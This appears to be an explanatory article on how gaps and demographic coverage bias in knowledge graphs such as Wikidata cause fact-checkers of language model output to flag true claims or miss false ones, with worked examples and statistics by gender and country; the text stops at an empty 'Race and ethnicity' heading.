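# Coverage bias in the knowledge graphs used to verify and correct AI outputs

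## What is a knowledge graph, and how is one used to check an AI's statements?

A knowledge graph is a database of facts about entities, such as people, places, books and drugs, and the relations between them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". Search engines and voice assistants have used such databases to answer questions since the early 2010s. Researchers now also use them to check language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write fluent text but get some facts wrong. Software compares the model's statements with the triples in the graph and flags or rewrites any that do not match.

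No graph contains every fact. Coverage is the share of a domain's true facts or entities that a graph contains. When coverage differs systematically between groups, places, languages, periods or subjects, the graph has a coverage bias. A checker that uses such a graph can mark true statements about a thinly covered subject as false and miss false ones.

Specialists still disagree about what counts as a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs*, a tutorial by Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), defines one broadly as a graph that gathers and conveys knowledge about the real world, with entities as its nodes and relations as the edges between them. According to the tutorial, an editor can record incomplete information by leaving out an edge. In its running example, a tourism database for Chile, a food truck festival has no start date because nobody has entered one yet. The graph would look the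 same if the festival had never had a date. Anyone building a checker therefore has to choose whether to treat a missing edge as false (the closed-world rule) or unknown (the open-world rule).

### Inside a Wikidata entry

Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit. Its entry for Marie Curie has the identifier Q7186, because names can repeat and vary between languages. For human readers, the entry also has a label ("Marie Curie"), a short description ("French-Polish physicist and chemist") and aliases such as Maria Skłodowska-Curie. Relations have identifiers too. "Field of work" is P101 and chemistry is Q2329, so the fact that Curie worked in chemistry is recorded as Q7186, P101, Q2329, whatever the user's language.

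*Wikidata in brief* (Lih, 2018), a one-page guide for editors, uses the same entry to show the two things that can be attached to a triple, qualifiers and references. A qualifier adds a detail to the fact. For example, Curie's entry has "award received, Nobel Prize in Chemistry" with the qualifier "point in time, 1911". A reference gives the source, which editors add through the relations "stated in" or "reference URL".

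Some qualifiers only add detail to a statement, but others restrict it to a time, a place or a jurisdiction, and a program that drops them changes what the statement means. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) gives the example of the actor George C. Scott, who was married to Colleen Dewhurst from 1960 until their divorce in 1965. A checker that reads only the bare triple "Scott, spouse, Dewhurst" would accept the claim that she was his wife in 1966.

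It is unclear how many Wikidata statements have a qualifier. Falquet and Aljalbout counted 1.62 billion statements on January 1, 2025, about 20% of them with a qualifier. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, counted 1.70 billion in November 2025 and found a qualifier on 36%. Growth can hardly explain the difference, since the total rose by about 75 million, while the number of qualified statements would have had to rise by about 280 million. Presumably the two teams count differently. Shen and colleagues also found at least one reference on 72% of statements. A checker that takes the graph as its standard of truth still relies on the 28% that have none.

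### Who fills the main graphs

Wikidata went online in October 2012 and had 123.6 million entries in October 2026, according to its main page. Anyone can edit it. About 24,000 volunteers do so in a given month, and bots copy in large amounts of data from other databases.

Wikidata's total size overstates its usefulness for checking facts about people and places. About a third of its items have been descriptions of scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers. In Falquet and Aljalbout's January 2025 data, 303 million statements record that one work cites another and 182 million name authors, together making up 30% of the graph. By comparison, 0.83 million statements record a spouse. The Wikimedia Foundation has since moved the scholarly articles out of the main graph into a separate query service, so a checker that queries only the main service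 will not find them.

DBpedia first came out in 2007, and its developers include the universities of Leipzig and Mannheim. Software extracts its facts from Wikipedia, mostly from the structured parts, and by June 2021 it held over 850 million triples. YAGO, which the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken started in 2008, also drew mainly on Wikipedia, along with a dictionary database and a gazetteer. Its current versions take their facts from Wikidata. These graphs are therefore less independent than their separate names suggest. If nobody has written a Wikipedia article on a subject, DBpedia has nothing to extract, and a fact missing from Wikidata will generally be missing from the current YAGO too.

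Freebase was a volunteer-built graph that the company Metaweb opened in 2007 and Google later bought. Google announced in 2014 that it would close Freebase in favor of Wikidata, and the site went offline in May 2016. Some of its data moved to Wikidata, and some helped to build Google's Knowledge Graph, which launched in 2012 and made the term "knowledge graph" popular. By Google's count, that graph reached 500 billion facts about 5 billion entities in 2020. Google names Wikipedia among its many sources, but the graph is closed and Google has published no documentation of how it works, so outsiders cannot measure its coverage as they can Wikidata's.

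Medicine has its own knowledge graphs, which specialists fill. Amazon researchers and university partners released the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph (DRKG) in 2020. It combines existing databases of drugs, genes and diseases so that researchers can look for new uses of old drugs. BioPortal, a repository at Stanford, hosts many separate biomedical vocabularies that institutions submit, along with links between their terms.

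### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a chatbot writes that Marie Curie worked in chemistry, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912, and spent her honeymoon cycling. A checker first splits this into three atomic claims, single statements that it can check one at a time. A language model usually does the splitting, and it has to restore what the sentence left implicit, so that "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912".

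The next step is entity linking, which matches each name in the text to its entry in the graph. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) gives an example in which a model has to find Douglas Adams's birthday. The model searches Wikidata for the name and gets back at least two men, an English science fiction writer (Q42) and an American environmental engineer (Q28421831). It picks the writer, fetches the facts listed under Q42, and finds the date of birth, 11 March 1952. Picking the writer is a reasonable guess when the question gives no other clue. But if a chatbot correctly states the engineer's birthday and the linking step picks the writer, the checker compares the correct date with the wrong man's entry and finds a conflict. This can happen to people who share a name with someone famous, and to people who have no entry of their own.

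Once the software has identified the entities, it fetches their triples. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in stages. It sends ready-made queries to Wikidata or DBpedia to collect the facts around each entity in the claim. If those facts aren't enough to judge the claim, it follows the graph one relation further and discards branches that look irrelevant. If the graph still has too little information, it searches the web, filters the passages, turns the useful ones into triples and adds them to the evidence.

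Then the software compares the claim with the triples. The graph may state the same fact differently, with a full date where the claim has only a year, or kilometers where the claim has miles. For FactNet, which pairs Wikidata's statements with passages from Wikipedia, Shen and colleagues wrote rules that treat two statements as the same fact when they differ only in the precision of a date, the unit or the rounding of coordinates. In a manual check, 1.7% of the groups merged by these looser rules were wrong.

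Finding a contradiction is harder than finding a match. Wikidata can list both "physicist" and "chemist" as Curie's occupation, so a triple with one is no evidence against the other. But a person has only one date of birth, so a different date is a conflict. A checker therefore needs to know whether each relation allows one value or several. Wikidata's editors have marked some relations, such as "capital", as normally taking a single value, but the mark is only a hint to editors and is not enforced. Shen and colleagues ran automatic rules of this kind over all of FactNet and found possible conflicts for 2.69% of the facts, which they left labelled as possible.

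In the last step, the checker gives each claim a verdict. A claim is supported if the graph contains a triple that matches it, including any qualifiers. It is contradicted if the graph contains a triple that cannot be true at the same time. If the graph contains neither, the verdict is "not enough information". In the example, the claim about Curie's field of work is supported. The claim that she won the prize in 1912 is contradicted because the qualifier gives the year as 1911, though a checker that ignored qualifiers would pass it. The cycling honeymoon did happen, but Wikidata has no ready place to record it, so the proper verdict is "not enough information".

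Some checkers lack that third label. Gong and colleagues define only two outcomes, supported and refuted, so their system has to choose one even when neither the graph nor the web offers good evidence.

### Flagging, correcting and scoring

A checker's verdicts can be used to flag claims, correct them or score a model. In flagging, the software shows the reader which claims it could not confirm, so the reader can look into them. In correcting, the software or the model rewrites the answer to agree with the graph, for example by changing 1912 to 1911, and may delete a claim the graph does not support. A reader who sees only the final version cannot tell what was changed. In scoring, researchers run many questions or claims through a model and publish the combined results as a grade, and nobody reads the individual verdicts. Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind from FactNet, which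 tests how well systems fill in missing triples, answer questions and check facts. If a checker wrongly rejects a true claim, flagging makes the reader trust it less, correcting can remove it, and scoring lowers the model's grade for a right answer.

### Who checks against graphs today

Most of the visible activity in 2025 and 2026 is research. Gong and colleagues tested their system on claims from Wikipedia, websites and article summaries. They report that it beat strong earlier methods by over five percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and refuted claims. The gain is hard to credit to the graph alone, since the system also searches the web and refines its own instructions as it goes.

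Wikimedia Deutschland, which develops Wikidata's software, announced a free service for AI developers in *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). The service turns Wikidata entries into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that a program can search by meaning as well as by exact name. The announcement lists fact-checking tools as a possible use but does not show that anyone has built one. The team had converted 30 million entries, according to The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025), out of about 119 million at the time. A checker that searches only the vectors would therefore cover about a quarter of Wikidata's entries.

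Companies disclose much less. In 2020, Hogan and colleagues listed what firms used their internal graphs for, including search, recommendations, advertising and risk assessment. The list predates today's chatbots and does not include checking a model's answers. Google clearly has the material for such checks, but without documentation an outsider cannot tell when a Google product uses the graph, the web, or both.

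Most current research systems that look up evidence before judging a claim search unstructured text rather than a graph, according to Gong and colleagues. Shen and colleagues list five standard test sets, none of which supplies triples as evidence. Limited coverage is a large part of the reason graphs are used less. Gong and colleagues criticize two earlier graph-based checkers, FactKG and ClaimPKG, for assuming that the graph contains the evidence, which is rarely true for real-world claims. They also criticize text search because a passage can closely resemble a claim without bearing on whether it is true. A triple with the right subject and relation does bear on it, so they still query the graph first and search the web only when the graph's evidence is insufficient.

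### Random gaps and coverage bias

An editor who fills in a hundred birthplaces and accidentally skips one leaves a random gap. Random gaps lower a checker's accuracy about equally for everyone. Coverage bias lowers it more for some groups than for others, and the overall error rate can hide this completely. Suppose a checker rejects any claim it cannot find in its graph, and it is given 1,000 true claims about birthplaces, 500 for people from each of two regions. Two graphs each lack 200 of these facts. The graph with random gaps is missing 100 for each region, while the biased graph is missing 10 for one region and 190 for the other. The checker wrongly rejects 20% of the claims with either graph, but with the biased graph it rejects 2% of the claims about people from one region and 38% of those about people from the other.

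Wikidata's gaps are at least partly biased. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves et al., 2025) gathers 45 publications that measured what Wikidata lacks. It describes a long tail of many entities about which the graph records very little, along with a number of systematic gaps. Part of the cause is that few volunteer editors contribute across the whole of Wikidata, and most keep to a few areas that interest them. As the graph grows, it also becomes harder to see what is missing. Wikimedia Deutschland counts its diverse volunteers as an advantage because they can help Wikidata reflect underrepresented topics, but this works only for topics that some of them care about.

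## How does a missing fact become a mark against a true statement?

A true claim can fail a check against a knowledge graph in several ways. The person or thing it concerns may have no entry. The software may match the name to a better-known namesake. The entry may lack the fact, or the graph may have no relation to express it. The graph may also list some of the true values and omit the one in the claim, so the claim appears to contradict the graph. The verdict then depends on how the checker treats facts it cannot find.

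### Where the gap enters

If a person has no entry, entity linking should report that there is none. But according to *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025), all but one of the leading systems assume that every name has a match in the graph, so they attach the name to some other entry. Systems that can report a missing entry sometimes do so wrongly. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) examines 100 results scored as wrong from a linker for historical texts, and a prominent cause was that the linker reported no entry for a name that had one. In 18 of the 100 cases, the linker was right and the test data wrong, mostly because annotators had marked names as missing that were in the graph.

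A linker can mistake even a person who has an entry for a more prominent namesake. Most texts are about prominent people, so guessing the prominent one is usually right. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a bare "Elvis", which probably means Elvis Presley because the web has about ten times as much about him as about Elvis Costello. Linkers usually estimate these odds by counting how often Wikipedia links with that wording lead to each article. If Wikipedia's volunteers have neglected a person, the linker is therefore more likely to choose a namesake, before the checker has looked up any facts.

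*Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021) uses the term "entity overshadowing" for cases where two entities share a name and the linker ranks the more common one above the correct one. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) gives the example "Michael Jordan published a paper on machine learning". A human reader picks the scientist, but a typical linker of the time picked the basketball player. People did equally well with common and overshadowed entities. Current language models may use context better than those linkers did. Overshadowing differs from obscurity, since a famous person like Elvis Costello can be overshadowed, while an unknown person with a unique name has nobody to be confused with.

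Linking to a namesake can also hide an error. If a chatbot wrote that Michael Jordan the scientist had won six NBA championships, a checker that linked the name to the basketball player would mark the claim as supported.

The simplest gap is an entry that lacks the fact. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, found that 36% of people in a December 2015 copy of Wikidata had a birthplace listed. Everyone has a birthplace, so the other 64% of entries were incomplete. Wikidata has grown a great deal since, but it is still often hard to tell an incomplete entry from a complete one, because graphs mostly store positive facts. YAGO, for example, could record that Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama but not that he never married anyone else. Wikidata's editors can mark a relation as having no value for an entity, but they mostly do this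 by hand.

Some true claims don't fit any relation in the graph. Einstein played the violin as a hobby, but a graph may have no relation for hobbies, partly because it is unclear what counts as one. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, ask whether going for walks or eating chocolate would qualify. A careful checker gives up on such a claim, but a careless one may force it into the nearest relation, such as occupation, and then find that "violinist" does not match "physicist".

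Incomplete lists cause the most misleading errors because the checker finds evidence that seems to refute the claim. Razniewski and colleagues use an invented entry for Marie Curie that lists only Polish citizenship, though she also held Russian and French citizenship. A checker that allows only one citizenship per person would compare "French" with "Polish" and mark the true claim that she was a French citizen as contradicted.

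Several of these failures appear together in a small test reported in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2025). The researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 write out facts about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War, and automatically checked 76 of them against Wikidata. The program confirmed 36, failed to find 13, could not handle the relation in one, and marked 26 as contradicted. The researchers then checked those 26 by hand and found that 24 were true. The program had looked up the wrong entries. For "Hamlet" it had found the 1948 film instead of the play, so Shakespeare's authorship failed the check.

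The program confirmed none of the nine claims about who influenced whom, which Garrido-Merchán and Puente attribute to Wikidata's poor coverage of that relation. (Their breakdown by relation adds up to 67 facts instead of 76, so its figures are approximate.) They report a corrected accuracy of 97% for the model, but that figure excludes the 14 facts that the program could not find or handle. Hardly any subjects have fuller entries than Shakespeare and the Second World War, so the test provides little evidence about coverage bias between people. It does show that most of a checker's rejections can be wrong even on well-covered subjects.

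### Three rules for what the graph leaves out

Under the closed-world rule, the checker treats every fact missing from the graph as false. This works for databases that somebody keeps complete, such as a list of a company's employees or a sports league's members. The Chilean tourism graph that Hogan and colleagues use as their example has no edge for a flight between Viña del Mar and Arica, so a closed-world system would answer that no such flight exists. If someone later adds the flight, the graph will contradict the earlier answer.

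Most large public graphs follow the open-world rule, which treats a missing fact as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues point out that, taken strictly, this rule never allows the answer "no", since any missing fact might be true. To refute a claim, a checker needs additional information, such as that each person has only one birthplace.

The partial completeness assumption lies between the two. If the graph lists at least one value of a relation for an entity, the checker assumes the list is complete and treats any other value as false. If the graph lists none, the checker treats any claimed value as unknown. *On the Effectiveness of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022) gives the example of two mathematicians. The graph records Brazil as Artur Ávila's country of birth, so a claim that he was born in Argentina counts as false. It has no birthplace for Graciela Boente, so the same claim about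 her counts as unknown. Researchers adopted this assumption because software that learns general rules from a graph needs examples of false facts, and the graph contains few.

The rules give different verdicts on the same claims. The table applies them to the invented Curie entry, which lists Polish citizenship but no spouse.

| Claim about Marie Curie | In reality | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule | Partial completeness |
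|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Polish citizen | True | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| She was a French citizen | True | False | Unknown | False |
| She was an Australian citizen | False | False | Unknown | False |
| Her husband was Pierre Curie | True | False | Unknown | Unknown |
| Her husband was Albert Einstein | False | False | Unknown | Unknown |

Each of the three rules treats the French and Australian claims alike, and the two husbands alike. The rules make different mistakes, but none can tell the true claim from the false one, because the entry holds the same information about both.

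Partial completeness works better for some relations than for others. Galárraga and colleagues tested it on the 2015 copy of Wikidata by asking crowd workers to search the web for values that the graph lacked. Where Wikidata listed at least one citizenship for a person, the list was complete in 95% of cases. The figure was 88% for spouses, 80% for universities attended, 57% for brothers and 15% for children. For birthplaces it was 100% by definition, since a person has only one. The figure for children probably rests on a handful of people, because the other percentages imply that only a few percent of people had any child recorded. The figures may also be too high. The workers looked at only the first four search results, so a list would pass as complete if none of those pages mentioned the missing child or spouse, which is most likely for obscure people.

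For children, the closed-world rule did better than partial completeness. It was right for 54% of people, presumably because many of them had no children to record, while a person with one listed child usually had others that the graph lacked. Partly filled entries therefore produce the most false contradictions, since empty entries produce none under partial completeness and full entries produce none under any rule.

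A checker could try to infer from the graph which relations take only one value. Galárraga and colleagues define a relation's functionality as the number of entities with at least one value for it, divided by the number of triples that use it. If 100 people have 250 recorded children between them, the functionality is 0.4. For birthplace it is 1, and for citizenship it is close to 1. Partial completeness is safest when the figure is near 1, but the figure is calculated from the same incomplete data. If editors had entered only one citizenship for every person with two or three, citizenship would score exactly 1, and a checker would treat any second citizenship as a contradiction.

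Hogan and colleagues describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, in which people who know the data declare certain parts complete. The tourism board could declare its list of flights complete but not its list of restaurants. Somebody has to vouch for each part declared complete, and a volunteer-built graph that covers the whole world rarely has such a person.

Some checkers apply the closed-world rule without anyone having decided on it. In a system with only two labels, like that of Gong and colleagues, "refuted" is a natural label for a claim with no evidence. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking, meaning methods whose results a second program can verify. They write that fact-checkers routinely mistake a lack of proof for a claim for proof that it is false, and they list this among eleven open problems.

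The same confusion arises when a language model does the judging. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a checker whose instructions include a "critical rule" that missing evidence never justifies the verdict "refuted". That verdict requires a positive statement in the evidence that is incompatible with the claim. According to the paper, a naive judge without this rule treats missing evidence as refutation and overstates the rate of false claims.

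### What coverage does to the flags

A false flag is a true claim that the checker marks as false or unsupported. The hypothetical example below shows how the number of false flags depends on coverage. Let a be the share of a model's claims that are true, and c the share of those true claims that the graph contains. Assume the graph contains no errors and entity linking always works.

If a share a of a model's claims are true and the graph contains a share c of those true claims, a closed-world checker passes a share ac of all claims and flags the remaining 1 − ac, because it passes a claim only if it is true and in the graph. The flagged claims are the model's real errors, 1 − a, and the true claims missing from the graph, a(1 − c). The share of flags that fall on true claims is therefore a(1 − c)/(1 − ac).

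Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about a well-covered subject and 1,000 about a thinly covered one, and 900 of each are true. For the well-covered subject, c is 0.9. The checker passes 810 claims and flags 190, or 19%. Of those flags, 100 are real errors and 90, or 47%, are false flags. For the thinly covered subject, c is 0.5. The checker passes 450 claims and flags 550, or 55%. Of those flags, 450, or 82%, are false flags. The model is equally accurate on both subjects, but if it were graded by the share of claims the checker passes, it would score 81% on one and 45% on the other.

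In practice a model is probably less accurate on thinly covered subjects, because less has been written about them. If only 70% of its claims about the second subject were true, the checker would flag 65% of all those claims, and 54% of the flags would be wrong. Some of the extra flags would be correct, but a reader who saw only the flag rates could not tell how many.

The formula also implies that flags become less reliable as models improve. With 90% coverage and a model that is right 99% of the time, the checker flags 109 of 1,000 claims, and 99 of those are true. More than half the flags are wrong whenever c is below 2 − 1/a. That threshold is about 89% for a model that is right 90% of the time and about 99% for one that is right 99% of the time.

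The relevant c is the graph's coverage of the claims a model makes, which can be higher than its coverage of all facts. People ask chatbots about famous people more often than about obscure ones, and the graphs also contain more facts about famous people. The average false-flag rate therefore understates the rate for less famous subjects.

### What happens if only contradictions count

A checker can avoid most false flags by flagging only claims that the graph contradicts, but it will then let some false claims through. Suppose all the claims are about birthplaces. The graph can contradict a false claim only if it records the person's real birthplace, and the chance of that is again c.

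The checker catches 90 of the 100 errors for the well-covered subject and 50 of the 100 for the thinly covered one. It raises no false flags for either.

| Rule and coverage, per 1,000 claims | Claims flagged | False flags | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world, c = 0.9 | 190 | 90 | 0 |
| Closed-world, c = 0.5 | 550 | 450 | 0 |
| Contradictions only, c = 0.9 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Contradictions only, c = 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

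Both rules judge answers about the thinly covered subject less reliably, but in opposite directions. The closed-world rule makes these answers look far worse than they are. When only contradictions are flagged, they look better than answers about the well-covered subject, with 50 flags instead of 90, even though 5% of their unflagged claims are false, compared with 1% for the other subject.

The contrast is larger for relations that allow several values. If the graph lists two of a scientist's awards, a made-up third award contradicts nothing, so a checker that flags only contradictions would never catch it, however good its linking. A checker that assumes partial completeness would catch it, but would also reject every real award missing from the list. Razniewski and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Curie won 37 awards and the graph lists two. The assumption would then turn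 true claims about the other 35 into contradictions.

Showing "not enough information" as a separate verdict at least keeps the checker from presenting a gap as an error. In the birthplace example, 100 claims about the well-covered subject would get this verdict, and 500 about the thinly covered one. Ninety percent of the claims in each group are true, the same share as among all the model's claims, so a reader learns nothing from the verdict about whether a claim is right. A later section considers whether it helps to have the system decline to answer in such cases.

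### Why no rule avoids both costs

Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that no rule of a certain kind can avoid both false flags and missed errors. They start from the evidence a system has, which is usually less than the graph contains. The software picks a version of the graph, links names, retrieves some triples and filters them by date, and at any of these stages it can lose a fact that is in Wikidata.

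They give a claim one of four statuses relative to this evidence. "Supported" and "contradicted" are the usual verdicts. The other two divide what most checkers would label "not enough information". A claim is unsupported if the evidence neither backs it nor conflicts with it, and out of schema if the graph has no way to express it. The distinction helps whoever maintains the system, since a new search or triple can settle an unsupported claim, while an out-of-schema claim stays unsettled until someone adds a suitable relation or consults another source.

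They prove that a hard rule, which either keeps a claim or rejects it, cannot both keep every true claim missing from the available evidence and reject every false one if it relies only on that evidence.

Their example is a question that asks when Lou Seal's team last won the World Series, the championship of American baseball. Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants, whose most recent title, in the example, is from 2014. Suppose a language model answers "2014", and the system has retrieved the triple that links Lou Seal to the Giants but has no triple for the title. The answer could be true, with the triple for the 2014 title missing, or false, with the triple for a different year missing. The system has the same evidence in both cases, so the rule must make the same decision. If it keeps the answer, it keeps a false claim in the second case, and if it rejects the answer, it rejects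 a true claim in the first.

Choosing at random does not help. If the rule keeps the answer with probability p, it wrongly rejects it in the first world with probability 1 − p and wrongly keeps it in the second with probability p. These error probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

Li and Song call the result elementary, and it does follow almost directly from the setup. It is still useful because it shows that a larger model or a cleverer search over the same evidence cannot recover a difference that the evidence does not contain.

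The argument holds only when both worlds are possible. If the evidence is known to include every World Series winner, a missing triple for the Giants in 2014 means that they did not win that year, and rejecting the answer is correct. Li and Song accept hard rules in such cases. They also prove that if the evidence covers all the correct answers, discarding every other answer can only raise the probability that the system gives to the correct ones.

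The theorem shows that a hard rule cannot be right about every claim, but the rule could still be right about 99% of them. A given checker's error rate depends on coverage and on how often the model is right. The theorem also does not cover a system that gathers more evidence, for example by searching the web for World Series results, although the same argument then applies to whatever the enlarged evidence still lacks. Li and Song ran no experiments, so the paper does not show that softer rules give more accurate answers, and they say that soft rules may not always do so.

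A second result in the paper is about answers that depend on a chain of facts. If a hard rule keeps an answer only when the evidence contains every step, the chance of keeping a correct answer cannot exceed the chance that the evidence contains a complete chain. With a single possible chain and independent gaps, that chance is the product of the coverage of each step. Three steps at 90% coverage give 73%, and three steps at 50% give 12.5%. Li and Song note that real gaps tend to occur together. If the first entity in the chain has no entry, everything connected to it is missing too. Still, the independent case shows why a moderate difference in coverage between two subjects can become a large one for questions that take several steps to answer.

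### How much a missing fact should count

Li and Song's alternative makes an unsupported answer less likely without deleting it. The system multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate answer by e^(−λE), where E measures how badly the answer fits the evidence and λ sets how much the evidence counts, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "2014" a probability of 0.7 and gives 0.3 to another answer that the evidence fully supports. With a penalty λE of 1 for missing support, the probability of "2014" drops to 0.46. A hard rule amounts to an infinite penalty, which reduces it to zero. A contradicted answer should get a larger penalty than one that merely lacks support. Keeping "2014" as a candidate does not mean endorsing it, since the system can still look for more evidence or decline to answer.

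They propose that the penalty for missing support should grow with coverage, so that absence is only weak evidence against a claim when coverage is low. In the earlier example, a relation such as awards can have many values, so a recorded value cannot contradict a new one. A false claim is always missing from an error-free graph, while a true one is missing with probability 1 − c, where c is the coverage. Finding that a claim is missing therefore multiplies the odds that it is true by 1 − c.

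Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true. When coverage is 99%, a missing claim has only an 8% chance of being true, and a closed-world rule is reasonable. The chance rises to 47% at 90% coverage and 82% at 50% coverage. At 10% coverage it is 89%, almost the same as before checking. These figures match the shares of false flags calculated above, because a false flag under the closed-world rule is a missing claim that is true. For a relation with one value, such as birthplace, an empty entry is even weaker evidence. If the entry is equally likely to be empty whether or not the claim is true, it gives no reason to doubt the claim.

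Setting the penalty this way requires knowing the coverage for the specific subject, not just the average. Li and Song note that whether a fact is missing can depend on the popularity of the entity, the type of relation, the language and the source. Suppose half the claims concern a group with 90% coverage and half a group with 50%, and the checker uses the average, 70%, for both. It would then estimate a 73% chance that a missing claim is true. The real chance is 47% for the well-covered group and 82% for the other, so the checker penalizes missing claims too little in the first group and too much in the second.

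## Which people, places, languages and periods do the major graphs cover least?

How much a missing fact should count depends on how well the graph covers the subject, and coverage varies widely between groups. A graph can cover a group badly by having no entry for many of the group's members or by recording little about those it includes.

Most studies count the people or places in Wikidata and compare the result with the world's population, which does not measure coverage. A graph in which 22% of the people are women could still include the same share of notable women as of notable men. A few studies measure coverage by looking up each name on an outside list, such as the winners of a prize, but their results apply only to the people on that list.

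### The broad picture in November 2025

The newest figures covering people, places and languages together come from FactNet, which pairs Wikidata's facts with passages from 316 language editions of Wikipedia. They include only the 68% of facts that the software could match to at least one passage, so they are an incomplete guide to Wikidata.

Shen and colleagues found that 77% of the human subjects with a recorded gender were male and 22% were female. In their regional breakdown of facts about subjects with map coordinates, such as towns, rivers and buildings, Europe had 34%, North America 18%, East Asia 17%, South Asia 8%, Latin America and the Caribbean 7%, and the Middle East and North Africa 6%. Sub-Saharan Africa, which has over 1.2 billion people, had 5.0%, and Oceania, which has fewer than 50 million, had 4.7%.

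The language figures are less certain. Shen and colleagues write that five languages supply 63.4% of the matched passages, but the shares they list add up to 43.9%, with English at 17.6%, German at 8.0%, French at 7.0%, Spanish at 6.0% and Russian at 5.3%. The lower figure is probably right, since it agrees with their passage counts for each language. The bottom 200 languages supply 2.7%.

Part of the difference comes from the matching software, which missed an estimated 17% of the facts it should have found in the largest Wikipedias and 36% in the smallest. But this error is too small to explain the gap. The 151 Wikipedias with fewer than 10,000 articles supply 2.9% of the passages, and correcting for the missed matches would still leave them below 4%.

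### Women

Researchers have studied the gender gap in Wikidata more than any other. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) found 5.5 million people in a copy from October 2019, of whom less than 22% were women. FactNet's figure for November 2025 is 22.1%, which suggests little change in six years, although the two studies counted slightly differently.

The share of women is higher in a newer count. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded data on 6.5 million people on August 6, 2026. Of the 5.2 million with a recorded gender, 28.7% were women and 0.02% had a nonbinary or transgender value. This is weak evidence that the share of women has risen, because the download covers only part of Wikidata. Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lost and Found*, counted 9.8 million people with a recorded gender in a complete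 copy of Wikidata. Everyone in Kronk's data has an English name, so the download may have left out people whose entries have none.

To test whether Wikidata is more likely to omit women than men, Zhang and Terveen searched it for people who had won awards since 1980 from five American academic societies, in chemistry, psychology, sociology, computer science and economics. Men and women were about equally likely to have an entry, and the women's rate was slightly higher in four of the five fields.

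Women's entries were also nearly as full as men's. Zhang and Terveen compared about 1,600 entries in the same five professions, all for American citizens born since 1950. The women's entries had an average of 18.35 facts, 7% fewer than the men's 19.74. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of languages in which an entry had a name, the number of links to Wikipedia or an automatic quality score.

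These results apply to American academics, a group that Wikidata covers well. They provide little evidence about women in other countries or earlier centuries, and the historical numbers below are much worse.

### Countries

Countries differ enormously in entries per inhabitant but much less in facts per entry. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) counts the people in Wikidata by citizenship for twelve countries and the Arabian Peninsula, and all the triples that have these people as their subject. The table shows ten of the countries. The last two columns are calculated from these counts and approximate 2022 populations.

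| Citizenship | People with an entry | Entries per million inhabitants | Facts per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 259,067 | 3,800 | 22 |
| Germany | 242,894 | 2,900 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 156,601 | 2,300 | 24 |
| Australia | 52,172 | 2,000 | 18 |
| United States | 426,281 | 1,300 | 24 |
| Japan | 152,003 | 1,200 | 18 |
| Brazil | 69,908 | 330 | 15 |
| South Africa | 14,535 | 240 | 16 |
| Kenya | 3,220 | 60 | 14 |
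| India | 55,083 | 40 | 13 |

France has nearly a hundred times as many entries per inhabitant as India, but only 1.7 times as many facts per entry. The main gap between countries is therefore missing entries. Among people who have entries, a checker would find somewhat fewer facts about those from India or Kenya than about those from France.

The table's figures can include catalogue numbers from libraries and other databases, which probably raise the Western figures more than the others. People who lived under British rule in India may be listed under a different citizenship in Wikidata, which would lower the Indian count. Das and colleagues chose countries with some of the largest numbers of people on their continents, so many countries outside the study probably have worse coverage than Kenya.

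An earlier study, *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter, 2021), found that 57% of the people in Wikidata were citizens of European countries, which have 9% of the world's population. North America had 16% of the people and 5% of the population, while Asia had 18% of the people and 55% of the population. The study's figure for Africa, 0.00%, cannot be right, because Das and colleagues found over 14,000 South Africans in Wikidata. The study counted only the 50 most common countries of citizenship, and presumably none of those was African. It also compared everyone in Wikidata, including the dead, with today's population.

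Kronk's figures for August 2026 still tilt strongly toward Western Europe and North America, which account for about 53% of the citizenship statements and 14% of the world's population. This is not evidence of improvement on the 2021 figures, because Shaik and colleagues counted all of Europe. Kronk's data contain 5.2 million citizenship statements for 2.5 million people, about two each. Wikidata usually lists one citizenship per person, so some of the statements may be duplicates.

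Kronk found that women from outside Western Europe and North America were more underrepresented than women overall or people from outside those regions overall. Their share of entries was only about a ninth of their share of the world's population.

### Race and ethnicity

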